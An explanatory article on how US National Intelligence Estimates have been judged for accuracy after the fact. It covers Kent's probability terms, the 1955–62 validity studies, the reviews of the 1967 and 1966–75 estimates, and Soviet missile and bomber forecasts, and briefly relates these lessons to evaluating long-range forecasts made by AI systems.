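# Retrospective accuracy reviews of long-range national intelligence estimates

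## What a long-range intelligence estimate is and how one is judged afterwards

In a September 1962 estimate, the US intelligence agencies argued that the Soviet Union would not station offensive missiles in Cuba. About a month later, American U-2 aircraft photographed the missiles there.

The paper was one of the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). An NIE is the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question about foreign affairs, with any dissents noted. The Congressional Research Service report *Intelligence Estimates* ranks NIEs as the most formal strategic analysis the agencies produce. It quotes a participant who refused to call them predictions and preferred "considered judgments as to the likely course of events". Even under that description, readers can later compare an estimate with what happened.

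The Cuba estimate could be checked within weeks, and much official analysis also looks only a short way ahead. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), deals mainly with the next year. A long-range estimate makes claims that can be checked only five or more years after it is written. A retrospective review compares an old estimate with what later happened, or with what was later learned. The CIA did the first such reviews internally. Outsiders could do their own once the government released the estimates, and Robert Gates, as Director of Central Intelligence, began declassifying all the NIEs on the Soviet Union. In the preface to a CIA collection of these documents, Gates invites researchers to judge the forecasts for themselves. He calls the agency's performance admirable overall but acknowledges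 that others disagree.

### Who writes the estimates

The CIA's first analysis office failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950. President Truman then put General Walter Bedell Smith in charge of the agency, and in November Smith brought in two historians, William Langer of Harvard and Sherman Kent of Yale, to run a new Office of National Estimates. Kent chaired its governing board from 1952 to 1967. Donald Steury, the CIA historian who edited Kent's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), thinks Kent's habits as a historian shaped what the office did well. Kent looked for long trends and tended to see crises as blips, so in Steury's view the office handled Soviet military planning better than sudden changes in the Soviet leadership.

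The Nixon administration abolished the office in 1973. Two former chairmen of its successor report in GOOD that the Director of Central Intelligence, James Schlesinger, and the national security advisor, Henry Kissinger, found the board too detached and academic. The next director, William Colby, replaced it with national intelligence officers, who were senior specialists in a region or a subject. They became the National Intelligence Council, which ODNI's *Who We Are* dates to 1979. The council is now part of ODNI.

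Under Kent, an estimate went through a fixed series of steps (Kent 1975). The agencies scheduled the paper, and the Office of National Estimates wrote terms of reference that defined the paper's subject and the questions it had to answer. The agencies sent in written contributions, the office drafted a text from them, and the agencies' representatives argued over the draft. A committee of the agency heads, chaired by the Director of Central Intelligence, gave final clearance. The estimate was the director's own, and even a clear majority of the agency heads could not outvote the director. They could try to persuade the director, and they could dissent, usually in a footnote.

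Dissenting footnotes complicate any later review, because one NIE can contain two answers. Suppose the main text gives 200 missiles, a footnote from a dissenting service gives 400, and the true number is 380. The agreed estimate was far too low, but a reviewer who reads only the main text will miss that the dissenting service was nearly right.

It is unclear how fully the Council still combines the agencies' views. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the CIA had cut back its contributions to the Council's work, including assessments on Iran (*Top US spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, Miami Herald, 2026). Griffin's *Estimating the estimators* describes staff cuts at ODNI and the departure of several senior Council members that summer. By November, two officials were saying that the CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the Council (*US officials say intelligence sharing fractured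 during Trump's second term*, The Jerusalem Post). A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully".

### What "probably" is supposed to mean

In March 1951 the agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for CIA colleagues, Kent recalls then asking the other board members what odds they had in mind. Although they had all approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 in favor of an attack to 80 to 20 in favor.

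Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix this by tying words to numbers. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, then decided that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five steps. They kept "possible" off the scale, for things that were neither certain nor ruled out and for which nobody could justify giving odds, and they wanted writers to stop putting adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on an official chart and nagged people about their wording instead.

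Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey from the same period in which intelligence people largely agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed widely about most other expressions. The agencies eventually adopted an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to choose from seven bands, shown here beside Kent's five.

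| Kent's term | Kent's odds | ODNI's terms | ODNI's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| | | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
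| | | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

"Probable" means a slightly lower chance on ODNI's scale than on Kent's. Kent's scale also has gaps (it has no word for a 15% chance), and Kent was not perfectly consistent. His essay explains "unlikely" as about one chance in four, but his chart has 30%. ODNI also separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst may have high confidence that an event has an even chance of happening, though ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

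The phrase "we believe" is awkward for anyone reviewing Cold War estimates. Kent lists it as a synonym for "probable", so by his chart about a quarter of the statements that begin this way ought to turn out false. But the chart was never binding, and the phrase may have meant something firmer or weaker in a given paper, so any number a reviewer attaches to it is partly the reviewer's own judgment. A reviewer can't check a statement that something is "possible", with no further qualifier, because it fits every outcome.

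### Three kinds of claim and the evidence each one needs

Kent wrote that "estimating is what you do when you do not know." His 1964 essay illustrates more than one kind of not knowing. In it, a briefing officer reporting on a photo reconnaissance mission points on a map to a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. The runway is a fact. The officer adds that the field is "almost certainly" military, which is a judgment about something somebody already knows. The officer then says that the other country will probably lengthen the runway some day. Perhaps no one knows whether it will, because the country's leaders may not have decided.

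The size of the Soviet economy in a given year, like the airfield's purpose, is a fact about the present that the analyst has trouble getting access to. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) counts claims about such facts as estimates, just as it does forecasts. Its example is the 2007 NIE, in which the agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. The ground truth, meaning the evidence of what was really the case, is in the other state's files and factories. A defector may bring it next year, an archive may open after forty years, or it may never come out. Even full records may not settle the size of an economy, because it depends on the prices used to add up tanks, bread and apartments.

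A projection is a numerical forecast of a future quantity, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union will have in ten years, often with a low and a high figure. The due date is clear, and the ground truth is a count in the target year. Often that count is itself an intelligence estimate, made later with better cameras, so the reviewer is checking a poor estimate against a better one. The runway problem also applies. If Soviet planners had not yet decided how many missiles to build, there was no secret for the analysts to discover. And if Washington responded to the forecast by building more of its own missiles, Moscow may have changed its plans in turn.

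Qualitative judgments, such as whether a regime is stable, can't be settled by a count. If the government falls within a year, "stable" looks wrong, but if it lasts another twenty, it may have been stable or merely lucky. The reviewer has to decide what would have counted as instability, and by when, and should do so before looking at the outcome. Many such judgments have no date, such as a statement that discontent will grow "over time", so there is no set point at which to check them.

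Real estimates mix the three, and an error in one can affect the others. Suppose analysts put a country's output at 60 when it is really 40, and correctly forecast growth of 3% a year for ten years. They will project an output of about 81, when the true figure will be about 54. The projection is 50% too high, entirely because the starting measurement was wrong. A reviewer who checks only the final number will misjudge what the analysts did badly.

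### Calibration and hindsight

A reviewer can learn little from a single outcome about whether a probability judgment was sound. Kent thought a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was 65% likely, and none came. He was not necessarily wrong, since things with a 35% chance happen about a third of the time. With a batch of judgments, a reviewer can test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If analysts call twenty different things "probable" and mean 75%, about fifteen should happen.

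Twenty judgments is still a small sample. Even if each one really has a 75% chance of coming true, twelve or fewer will do so about one time in ten, through luck alone. That figure assumes the outcomes are independent, but the outcomes of judgments about one country seldom are, because a single change of leader can make half of them wrong. Long-range estimates are few and take a long time to check, so luck is hard to rule out. Formulas exist for turning such comparisons into a score, but Kent and his deputy, Abbot Smith, came to doubt that NIEs could be scored fairly.

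Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The Yugoslav case shows how it could affect a review. In March 1951, military preparations in the neighboring Soviet satellites led some board members to think war more likely than not. A reader who knows that no attack came will tend to see the same preparations as bluster, and to suppose that sensible people saw them that way at the time. The estimate's vague wording makes this easier. Its writers took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, so a friendly reviewer can assume the low end and call the estimate sound, while a hostile one can assume the high end and call it alarmist.

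### Whether it came true and whether it was reasonable

A reviewer can ask whether a judgment came true or whether it was reasonable given the evidence analysts had. A judgment can pass either test and fail the other. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts may follow excellent methods and still be wrong, and they treat telling poor judgment from bad luck as one of the main problems in assessing accuracy. Under ODNI's standard, which combines the two questions, analysts should make the most accurate judgments possible "based on the information available and known information gaps". Friedman and Zeckhauser object to listing accuracy among the standards of good method because, they argue, nobody can find out whether good method leads to accurate estimates, as one may hope, without defining and measuring the two separately.

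Cuba is a hard case for the reasonableness test. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) tries to explain why the board's estimate missed the missile deployment. Such a miss can be defended by arguing that the evidence did not yet point to the truth. But John McCone, then Director of Central Intelligence, set aside the analysts' advice and pressed for the U-2 flights that found the missiles. McCone's example does not prove the board careless, since a person can be right on a hunch, but it weakens the claim that nobody could reasonably have thought otherwise.

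The choice of cases matters as much as the test. Official post-mortems mostly follow famous failures, and Friedman and Zeckhauser think this gives a distorted picture. For example, Congress held hearings on why the agencies had not foreseen the Arab Spring of 2011, though almost everyone, including leaders in the region, had failed to foresee it. Reviewing every main judgment in a series of estimates avoids this distortion, but it counts the easy calls along with the hard ones.

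### Why the old reviews bear on AI

An AI strategic assessment is a judgment about long-range security, governance or technology questions that an AI system has written wholly or mostly by itself. For example, someone might ask a model how many nuclear warheads China will have in 2036. Developers replace their models so quickly that the system that gave the answer will be long out of use by the time anyone can check it, and its successors may reason quite differently. No AI system has a ten-year record of forecasts made in advance, but the intelligence agencies have several decades of dated, written forecasts, often with the dissents attached, and people have been trying to grade them since 1955. The agencies had a similar problem, because the analysts who wrote a ten-year estimate had often moved on before it could be checked. But the institution remained, with some continuity of staff and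 method, and could at least try to learn from the result.

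## The validity studies of 1955 to 1962 and the review of the 1967 estimates

Before 1955 the agencies reviewed their estimates only to find out what had hampered the writing. Their postmortems listed the gaps in collection and research behind a given paper but did not assess whether the estimate was right. By the end of 1954 they had written more than 50. The postmortems from early that year suggested that the agencies had too little raw information on the Soviet bloc, and that they had enough on most other places but had not studied it properly.

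On April 26, 1955, the Intelligence Advisory Committee, the group of agency heads that cleared every NIE, agreed to add another kind of review, called a validity study. Six months to a year after an estimate came out, the agencies would assess how good it had been "in the light of subsequent developments". In practice, they usually did this when the estimate was due for replacement. Each agency sent in a critique of the old paper with its contribution to the new one. The Board of National Estimates merged the critiques, and the agencies' representatives agreed on a text. The people who had written an estimate therefore also evaluated it.

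The agencies had produced nearly 150 of these studies by June 1962, covering more than 200 estimates. Most were a page or two long. The reviewers found judgments valid, found them flawed, or said it was too early to tell, and many verdicts fell in between ("partly in error", "valid but in need of updating"). They gave no counts or percentages, and no common criteria have turned up in the declassified files. When an estimate contained a number, the reviewers could be exact. In March 1955, for example, the agencies had expected French output to grow by almost 3% a year, and the reviewers noted that it grew by 6.3% in 1955. Most verdicts were favorable, though the reviewers spent most of their effort on what had gone wrong.

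### Verdicts that came too early

The CIA's *List of NIE Studies* collects studies finished between December 1955 and September 1958. The typical gap between an estimate and its review was about sixteen months. The longest was four years and nine months, for an August 1953 estimate on Israel. The reviewers thought almost all of that estimate's conclusions were still valid. The two exceptions concerned what were arguably the biggest developments in the area since 1953. The agencies had put too much faith in American influence to prevent a major Arab-Israeli clash, and they had not expected the Soviet Union to become active there.

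Some estimates looked five years ahead, and the reviewers admitted that they could not yet check many of the judgments, but they still tended to call the main ones sound. In June 1957 they reviewed an eleven-month-old estimate on Iraq's stability and confirmed its analysis "in virtually all major respects". Thirteen months later, army officers overthrew the Iraqi monarchy. An early review could also be too harsh. In 1953 the agencies had written that India's Congress Party had an "excellent" chance of winning the 1957 elections. Reviewers in 1956 thought this was probably too categorical, but Congress won easily.

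The most instructive study reviewed a December 1953 estimate on tropical Africa. Nearly three years after the estimate, the reviewers conceded that the agencies had underestimated how fast nationalist movements would grow, but they called the analysis "fundamentally correct". By the end of 1960 most of the region was independent, and a reviewer at that point would surely have treated the misjudged pace as the main error. The reviewers made much the same complaint about the estimates on Morocco, Tunisia and Algeria, where the agencies had seen the pressure for independence but misjudged its speed.

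### Algeria, an error taken apart

In September 1956 the agencies gave a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement within twelve months in Algeria, where nationalists were fighting French rule. Eleven months later the CIA's reviewers called this incorrect. They said the agencies had overestimated France's willingness to face the realities of the war and had not expected Guy Mollet's government to move steadily to the right. The agencies had also failed to foresee the armed intervention at Suez and the nationalist reaction to it in France. The reviewers did credit them with warning that the Suez dispute would delay a settlement and that the war would widen without one.

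This is a good one-page diagnosis but a weak basis for grading the estimate, because an event with a somewhat better than even chance fails to happen nearly half the time. On the same day, the committee took note of a study of the July 1956 estimate on France, in which the agencies had called an Algerian settlement unlikely in the near future. The reviewers marked that judgment correct. Neither study mentions that the agencies had made opposing judgments on the question within eight weeks.

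### Seven years of Soviet estimates

Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy, tried something more ambitious in the CIA's *A Study of National Intelligence Estimates on the USSR 1950-1957*, which he finished in May 1958. He reviewed about 85 estimates, from the first in November 1950 to the end of 1957, and planned to mark each judgment true or false. He soon gave up because the agencies still didn't know the facts about the Soviet Union of five or ten years earlier. Instead, he mostly had to compare old estimates with newer ones, which, as he pointed out, tested the agencies' consistency rather than their accuracy. Even this was often impossible, because the economic sections kept changing their base years and methods. The military figures were the easiest to compare, so his military chapter is the longest.

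Smith did settle on a sensible rule for reading. He read each paper as a reasonably careful customer would and ignored the escape clauses that its drafters had put in to protect themselves. He decided that the result was too personal for official use and should stay inside the office. ("The spring has come, and I have had enough of this job.")

He called three errors "truly serious". The agencies failed to foresee how Soviet conduct would change after Stalin died in March 1953, and for a long time they did not recognize the change. They gave no hint that the Eastern European satellites might revolt, as happened in late 1956. In 1955 they had written that organized, active resistance was unlikely in any of them over the next five years. They also missed the Soviet move into the Middle East in late 1955, months after saying that Moscow would almost certainly find Southeast Asia more promising.

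Smith suspected a fourth error, that the early estimates dwelt on the danger of general war when Soviet leaders may never have seriously considered it. If so, he thought, the agencies had done their readers "a grave disservice", but he could not find out what those leaders had been thinking. His list of lesser mistakes includes estimates of Soviet uranium-235 production that were too low by a factor of about four. He weighed these errors against hundreds of judgments he thought sound, including predictions that the Soviet state would stay stable after Stalin and that Moscow would keep favoring heavy industry and military power.

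Smith found it striking that the worst mistakes were all political and all came from "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur". He didn't think analysts should simply expect more change, because an estimate that Stalin's death would end Soviet hostility to the West would have been a far worse blunder than any the agencies made. He also proposed, as a general law, that analysts expect too much continuity from hostile countries and too much change from friendly ones, because those seem the safer ways to be wrong. The evidence on friendly countries is mixed. The agencies underrated Chancellor Adenauer's chances in West Germany's 1957 election, but they also failed to see how quickly France would give up Morocco and Tunisia.

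A similar study in May 1961 covered ten years of estimates on India. Its unnamed author thought the record good but ran into the same obstacles as Smith. One was that a prediction might have been good when the agencies made it but failed because American policy changed sharply after the estimate, "or perhaps even because of" it. The last known validity study dates from June 1962. Kent later recalled that his office was dismayed at not having done the job more convincingly, and relieved when the committee let the studies lapse.

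### The 1967 estimates after five years

Matthias (1967), in *Making Estimative Judgments*, looked for lessons in past misjudgments. In 1972 Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked for a review of the most important estimates of 1967, a year in which the Office of National Estimates had produced 67 NIEs and special NIEs. The reviewers chose about twenty of these for the CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972), left out the minor judgments, and admitted that the result was subjective.

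The review of the 1967 estimates found that the agencies' broad judgments about Soviet military capabilities and future behavior had generally held up, as had their judgments about the forces the Soviet Union already had in 1967. Forecasts of particular weapons and force sizes were "a more chancy business". The agencies had often underestimated how many weapons the Soviets would have and overestimated how fast their technology would advance. Some of the broad judgments were quite informative. For example, the agencies expected a large modern navy but doubted that Moscow intended to develop the ability to fight a major power in a distant limited war. Five years later, the Soviets had still not built the air and supply forces needed for such a war.

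Broad judgments may have held up well partly because they are hard to prove wrong. Kent recalled that in the validity studies his office could tell its good estimates from its bad ones especially when they concerned things it could count or date, such as economic growth or a new weapon's entry into service. It had much less success with estimates of less tangible things. Checking a numerical estimate also requires a reliable figure to compare it with. In 1958 Smith praised the estimates of the Soviet economy's size and growth as highly accurate, but he judged them mainly against the agencies' own later figures.

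The reviewers also found estimates for two or three years ahead more reliable than those for three to ten. For example, they judged the September 1967 estimate on Soviet foreign policy generally sound for 1968 and 1969, but it had failed to anticipate the more vigorous policy of the next two years. A five-year review can show the start of such a decline in reliability, but not how far it goes by year ten.

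The estimates were least accurate about sudden events. In April 1967 the agencies wrote that fear of great-power intervention had sobered those who wanted to settle the Arab-Israeli dispute by force, and would probably continue to do so. War broke out in June. In November they judged that communist military strength in South Vietnam was declining, which the reviewers considered correct, but a short epilogue described Hanoi as resigned to a long war of attrition. The Tet offensive came two months later. The CIA's reviewers nevertheless concluded that the 1967 papers had no serious deficiencies in identifying the main forces at work. This is a lenient test, which the 1953 estimate on tropical Africa would also have passed.

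### Smith's case against a box score

In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a classified article written in 1969, three years before the 1972 review, Smith argued against scoring estimates in general. He explained why he had no good answer when trainees asked him for the agencies' score. He concluded that a complete statistical audit was impossible, and that even if one could be finished, it would not show how good the papers were. Some of his reasons are stronger than others, and Friedman and Zeckhauser answered several of them in 2014.

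Smith counted at least 25,000 judgments in the 1,200 to 1,500 estimates written since 1950. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up if each graded one judgment a day. That is slightly optimistic, because Smith's total comes to about 1,300 judgments a year, and four people working ordinary years would grade about 1,000. The job needs five or six people, which is still a small staff, and a reviewer can always grade a sample instead.

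Correcting for easy claims is more difficult. Smith guessed that even if 95% of the judgments proved right, the figure would mean little, because most were "simply too easy". He compared the figure to a major league team's batting average against a sandlot side. A reviewer could count only the important judgments, but people will disagree about which those are. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest rating priority and predictability in advance, so nobody can adjust the ratings after seeing the outcome.

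Smith's best example shows the limits of that remedy. He imagines a sentence from about 1958 that begins by assuming no change in relations between the Soviet Union and China. Hardly anyone would have questioned it at the time, and raters would have marked it as easy, but after the two countries split it would have ranked among the worst errors on record. Smith himself listed Sino-Soviet relations among the agencies' successes in 1958. Assumptions that everybody shares have much more time to fail over ten years, so this objection is stronger for longer-range estimates.

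The wording of probabilities is a smaller obstacle than Smith supposed. He took "probable" to mean 60 or 65%, while Kent's chart put it at 75%, so the two close colleagues would have scored the same sentence differently. But a reviewer doesn't need to assign the word a number. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose grouping judgments by the word used and checking whether "likely" events happen more often than "even chance" events. This works however far ahead the estimates look, if there are enough judgments.

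Missing facts are a bigger problem. Smith gives the example of a politician whom the agencies believe to be in serious trouble. Nothing comes of it, and nobody ever learns whether the trouble was real. Similarly, nobody can check a conditional judgment if the condition never occurs. One of the 1967 estimates dealt with foreign reactions to three possible withdrawals of American troops from Europe, but the United States carried out none of them. In the 1970s officials kept a running score of political forecasts for one year and found the exercise "futile". Half the events never resolved. Many of the other forecasts came true "but not quite in the way described", or predicted things that were almost certain to happen.

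Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that it is still worth measuring what one can, and cite a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that scored 67% of 2,897 forecasts. That is fair, as long as nobody assumes the unscored judgments were as good as the scored ones. Some unscored judgments can be scored later, as archives open and more of the conditions attached to them come about, but not those that were too vague or had no date.

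Smith also thought that readers take away a paper's tone as much as its sentences. He noted that the September 1962 estimate on Cuba never called a missile deployment improbable, though every reader came away with that impression. Scoring the paper sentence by sentence would have missed its central error. His 1958 method, judging the impression a paper leaves on a careful reader, handles this reasonably well, but two reviewers may disagree about what that impression was. Today's fixed scale of probability words helps only if the drafters commit to one of those words.

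The hardest objection to answer is that governments act on estimates and can thereby change the outcome. In 1955 the agencies expected Brazil to drift to the left, but it stayed moderate, partly because Washington decided to send substantial economic aid. The CIA's reviewers gave a more complicated example from 1967, when the agencies estimated that by 1972 the Soviets might have missiles in service with several separately aimed warheads, accurate enough to destroy protected targets. Officials used this estimate to justify American missile defenses, which probably helped persuade Moscow to accept limits on its own defenses. The reviewers remarked that, in theory, the best estimate is one that proves wrong because policymakers heeded its warning. Over three to ten years, both sides have time to cancel or start weapons programs. Analysts can state their assumptions about American policy, but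 the forecast then becomes conditional, and nobody can check it if the policy changes.

Smith argued that no full score was possible, but he offered a partial one. He listed seven kinds of Soviet weapon, from jet bombers to missile submarines, and claimed that in fifteen or twenty years no important new system had appeared without advance notice in an NIE. He defined notice generously. In October 1953, for instance, the agencies said that the Soviet Union could develop a surface-to-air missile of its own design by 1955. By Smith's own account, the first Soviet surface-to-air missiles, based on a German design, were already in service around Moscow that year.

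The most practical lesson for long-range estimates is to check forecasts when they fall due. The validity studies took place when an estimate was due for replacement, usually well before then. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose a database that gives each judgment a date and prompts someone to check it on that date. The date could be ten years away, but someone would have to maintain the database until then.

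### Accuracy as an official standard

Official reviews after 1972 often covered a narrower subject, and those of 1976 and 1989 dealt only with Soviet strategic forces. Accuracy became a formal requirement in 2007, after the agencies' errors over Iraqi weapons. Intelligence Community Directive 203 on analytic standards, which ODNI reissued in 2015, made accuracy the eighth standard of good analytic practice. According to the directive, accuracy is sometimes hard to establish, and reviewers can judge it only afterwards, if the necessary information exists.

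Friedman and Zeckhauser wrote in 2014 that the agencies had no publicly known system for evaluating accuracy across their products. At about that time, ODNI was putting more staff and money into the problem. A 2004 law already required it to review the quality of analysis every year, and it began checking the key judgments in the products it examined, which is more systematic than anything the agencies had done in the 1950s. ODNI does not appear to have published the scores as of 2026. The closest thing to a published accuracy rate is a remark by Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA. He said in December 2016 that the agency tracks how its judgments hold up, and that the numbers look like fielding percentages in baseball, not batting averages. Major league fielders succeed on well over 95% of their chances, largely because most of the balls that reach them are routine.

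## Ten-year forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber forces

Forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers are better suited to retrospective review than almost any others the agencies made. They gave numbers and dates, and the agencies made new ones nearly every year. From the early 1960s American satellites photographed the launch sites, and from 1972 arms treaties capped the forces, so later analysts could count the weapons that earlier ones had predicted. Soviet records have since provided an independent check, at least on missile numbers. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet defense official, and concluded that American intelligence had known the makeup of the Soviet missile force well.

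An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach one superpower from the territory of the other, and most Soviet ones stood in underground silos. Submarines also carried ballistic missiles. Analysts counted both kinds of missile and heavy bombers as delivery vehicles. Early missiles had one warhead each. In the 1970s both sides began to fit missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, so a country could add warheads without adding missiles. A weapon reaches initial operational capability when its first units are ready for use.

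To project the whole force, analysts had to predict which new weapons would appear and when, how fast the Soviets would deploy them and retire the old ones, and how many warheads each weapon would carry. The NIEs' projections covered about five years at first and ten by 1965.

### The missile gap

Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 tankers, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a review of the Cold War estimates. U-2 photographs helped the CIA dispel fears of a "bomber gap" by 1958, but by then U.S. officials had begun to worry about Soviet missiles.

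The first NIEs on Soviet ICBMs forecast a working missile in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, the agencies changed the date to 1958 or 1959. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviets would have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the actual number in 1961 was four.

Air Force intelligence predicted many more missiles than the agreed text did, while the Army and Navy predicted fewer and came closer to the truth. The services disagreed partly over a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the pause meant that the missile worked and deployment had begun. The CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble. Satellite photographs settled the matter in 1961 by showing that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of the bulky first model and were waiting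 for a better one.

Garthoff blames the overestimates on a shortage of evidence and a tendency to lean toward the worst case. Analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than necessary. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also encouraged the overestimates by boasting that his factories would turn out missiles "like sausages".

### The buildup the agencies missed

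The next error was instead an underestimate. The Soviets held their force at 209 operational ICBM launchers from 1963 to 1965 and then expanded it very quickly. The figures below come from Garthoff's review.

| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers forecast | Target date | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | up to 700 | mid-1963 | about 209 |
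| June 1961 | up to 400 | mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The agencies' forecasts for the next year or two were good throughout the mid-1960s. Silos took many months to build and were visible to satellites, so analysts could largely count those already under construction. For longer forecasts, they had to guess how many missiles Moscow wanted. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, they struggled for most of the decade to find any criterion for estimating this number. They settled on the view that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent" and that a few hundred protected missiles would provide one. In 1964 they wrote that they did not expect Moscow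 to try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had decided that it needed more than 1,000 ICBMs.

In a 1961 dissent, the Air Force forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1966, which was far too high. In a 1964 dissent, it forecast 600 to 900 by mid-1970, which was too low but closer than the agreed text. A service that usually gives the highest number will look accurate whenever the true number is high, so a reviewer who examined only the 1964 estimate would have given the Air Force too much credit.

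The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the underestimates famous. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) tested the belief, held by many critics of American defense policy, that Washington always exaggerated the Soviet threat and then built up its own forces in response to the exaggerated threat. He used 51 newly declassified predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements for 1962 to 1972, leaving out short-term forecasts that covered only launchers already under construction. He chose these statements over the NIEs because their numbers were precise, the Secretary had used them to justify weapons programs, and the Secretary had said that the top of his range exceeded the highest figure in the NIEs.

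In February 1962, for example, the Secretary predicted 350 to 650 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1967. By then the Soviets had nearly 700. Wohlstetter concluded that the government had "systematically underestimated" Soviet deployments for far longer than the roughly three years of the missile gap.

Wohlstetter was right about those years, and Garthoff's figures from the NIEs show the same thing. But the 51 predictions amount to a few independent tests at most, because most concern a single buildup, forecast again each year by people with much the same assumptions. The series also starts in 1962, just after the worst overestimates. Wohlstetter refuted the claim that the government always guessed too high, but his evidence can't support a general rule that it guesses too low. In November 1974, the year his article appeared, the agencies issued the first of a long run of NIEs that erred on the high side.

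### The treaty years and the 1976 review

Forecasts improved greatly at the start of the 1970s. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers on each side. The agencies assumed that the Soviets would stay within the limits, and they projected the number of delivery vehicles accurately throughout the decade. They deserve some credit for trusting the agreement, but it also made forecasting much easier, because they could work from the agreed limits instead of having to estimate how many missiles Moscow wanted.

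In February 1976 Robert Hewitt and two colleagues finished *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, a review of the estimates of 1966 to 1975. Haines and Leggett (2001) reprinted its conclusions in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991*. The reviewers thought the agencies were good at working out what a new weapon was for soon after its first tests, usually well before it entered service. The agencies had also foreseen that the Soviets would have more accurate ICBMs with multiple warheads by the early or mid-1970s. Garthoff is less impressed by this forecast. He says the NIEs predicted such missiles "soon" year after year until the Soviets fielded them.

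The reviewers found the long-range forecasts of ICBM numbers much too low. They thought analysts had given too much weight to the obstacles to catching up with the United States and had exaggerated Soviet fears of provoking an American response. Analysts had also underrated the political and military pressure inside the Soviet Union to keep building, perhaps because they doubted that a lead in numbers had much military value.

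The agencies also failed to foresee a jump in payload. They knew the size of the Soviet silos but did not foresee that the Soviets might fit a much larger missile, able to carry more warheads, into a silo of the same width. They made a smaller error about a new submarine missile, estimating its range at 3,100 nautical miles until the Soviets flew one 4,200 miles in late 1972. Analysts had misjudged how full its fuel tanks were.

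The estimates of Soviet missile defenses were too high. In the late 1960s the agencies projected that the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 interceptor launchers, but by 1974 a treaty and its protocol limited them to 100 around Moscow. Analysts had recognized the weaknesses of the Moscow system but reasonably expected it to spread, because the Soviets had deployed expensive and flawed defenses before. The forecast is hard to score, though, since the Soviets accepted the limit in a bargain with Washington.

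The 1976 reviewers could judge forecasts of missile accuracy less reliably, because satellites could not photograph it. They believed that the agencies had expected accurate Soviet missiles too soon, but added that this was true only if the current estimates were correct. Those estimates overstated Soviet accuracy. In 1974 the agencies thought that half the warheads from the first multiple-warhead ICBMs would land within about 470 meters of the target. After 1976 they lowered this to about 400 meters, which increased the error, since the Soviet figure in the records Podvig used was 650 to 700 meters.

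For improved versions of the same missiles, the agencies estimated an accuracy of 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400. These errors fed a fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy the American Minuteman ICBMs in their silos. In 1981 the agencies wrote that the Soviets could already destroy 75 to 80% of them. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991.

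Garthoff, who relied heavily on the CIA's own later review, writes that the agencies underestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the early 1970s. Podvig's figures for the first multiple-warhead missiles contradict this, though it may be true of other types. If the claim is mistaken, it is probably because the CIA's reviewers could check the old estimates only against newer American ones.

Almost none of the ten-year forecasts in the 1976 review's period had come due when it was written. The review could show that the estimates of the 1960s had failed to convey how determined the Soviets were to build up their forces, but it was too early to show that the estimates of 1974 and 1975 were too high.

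### Weapons that arrived late

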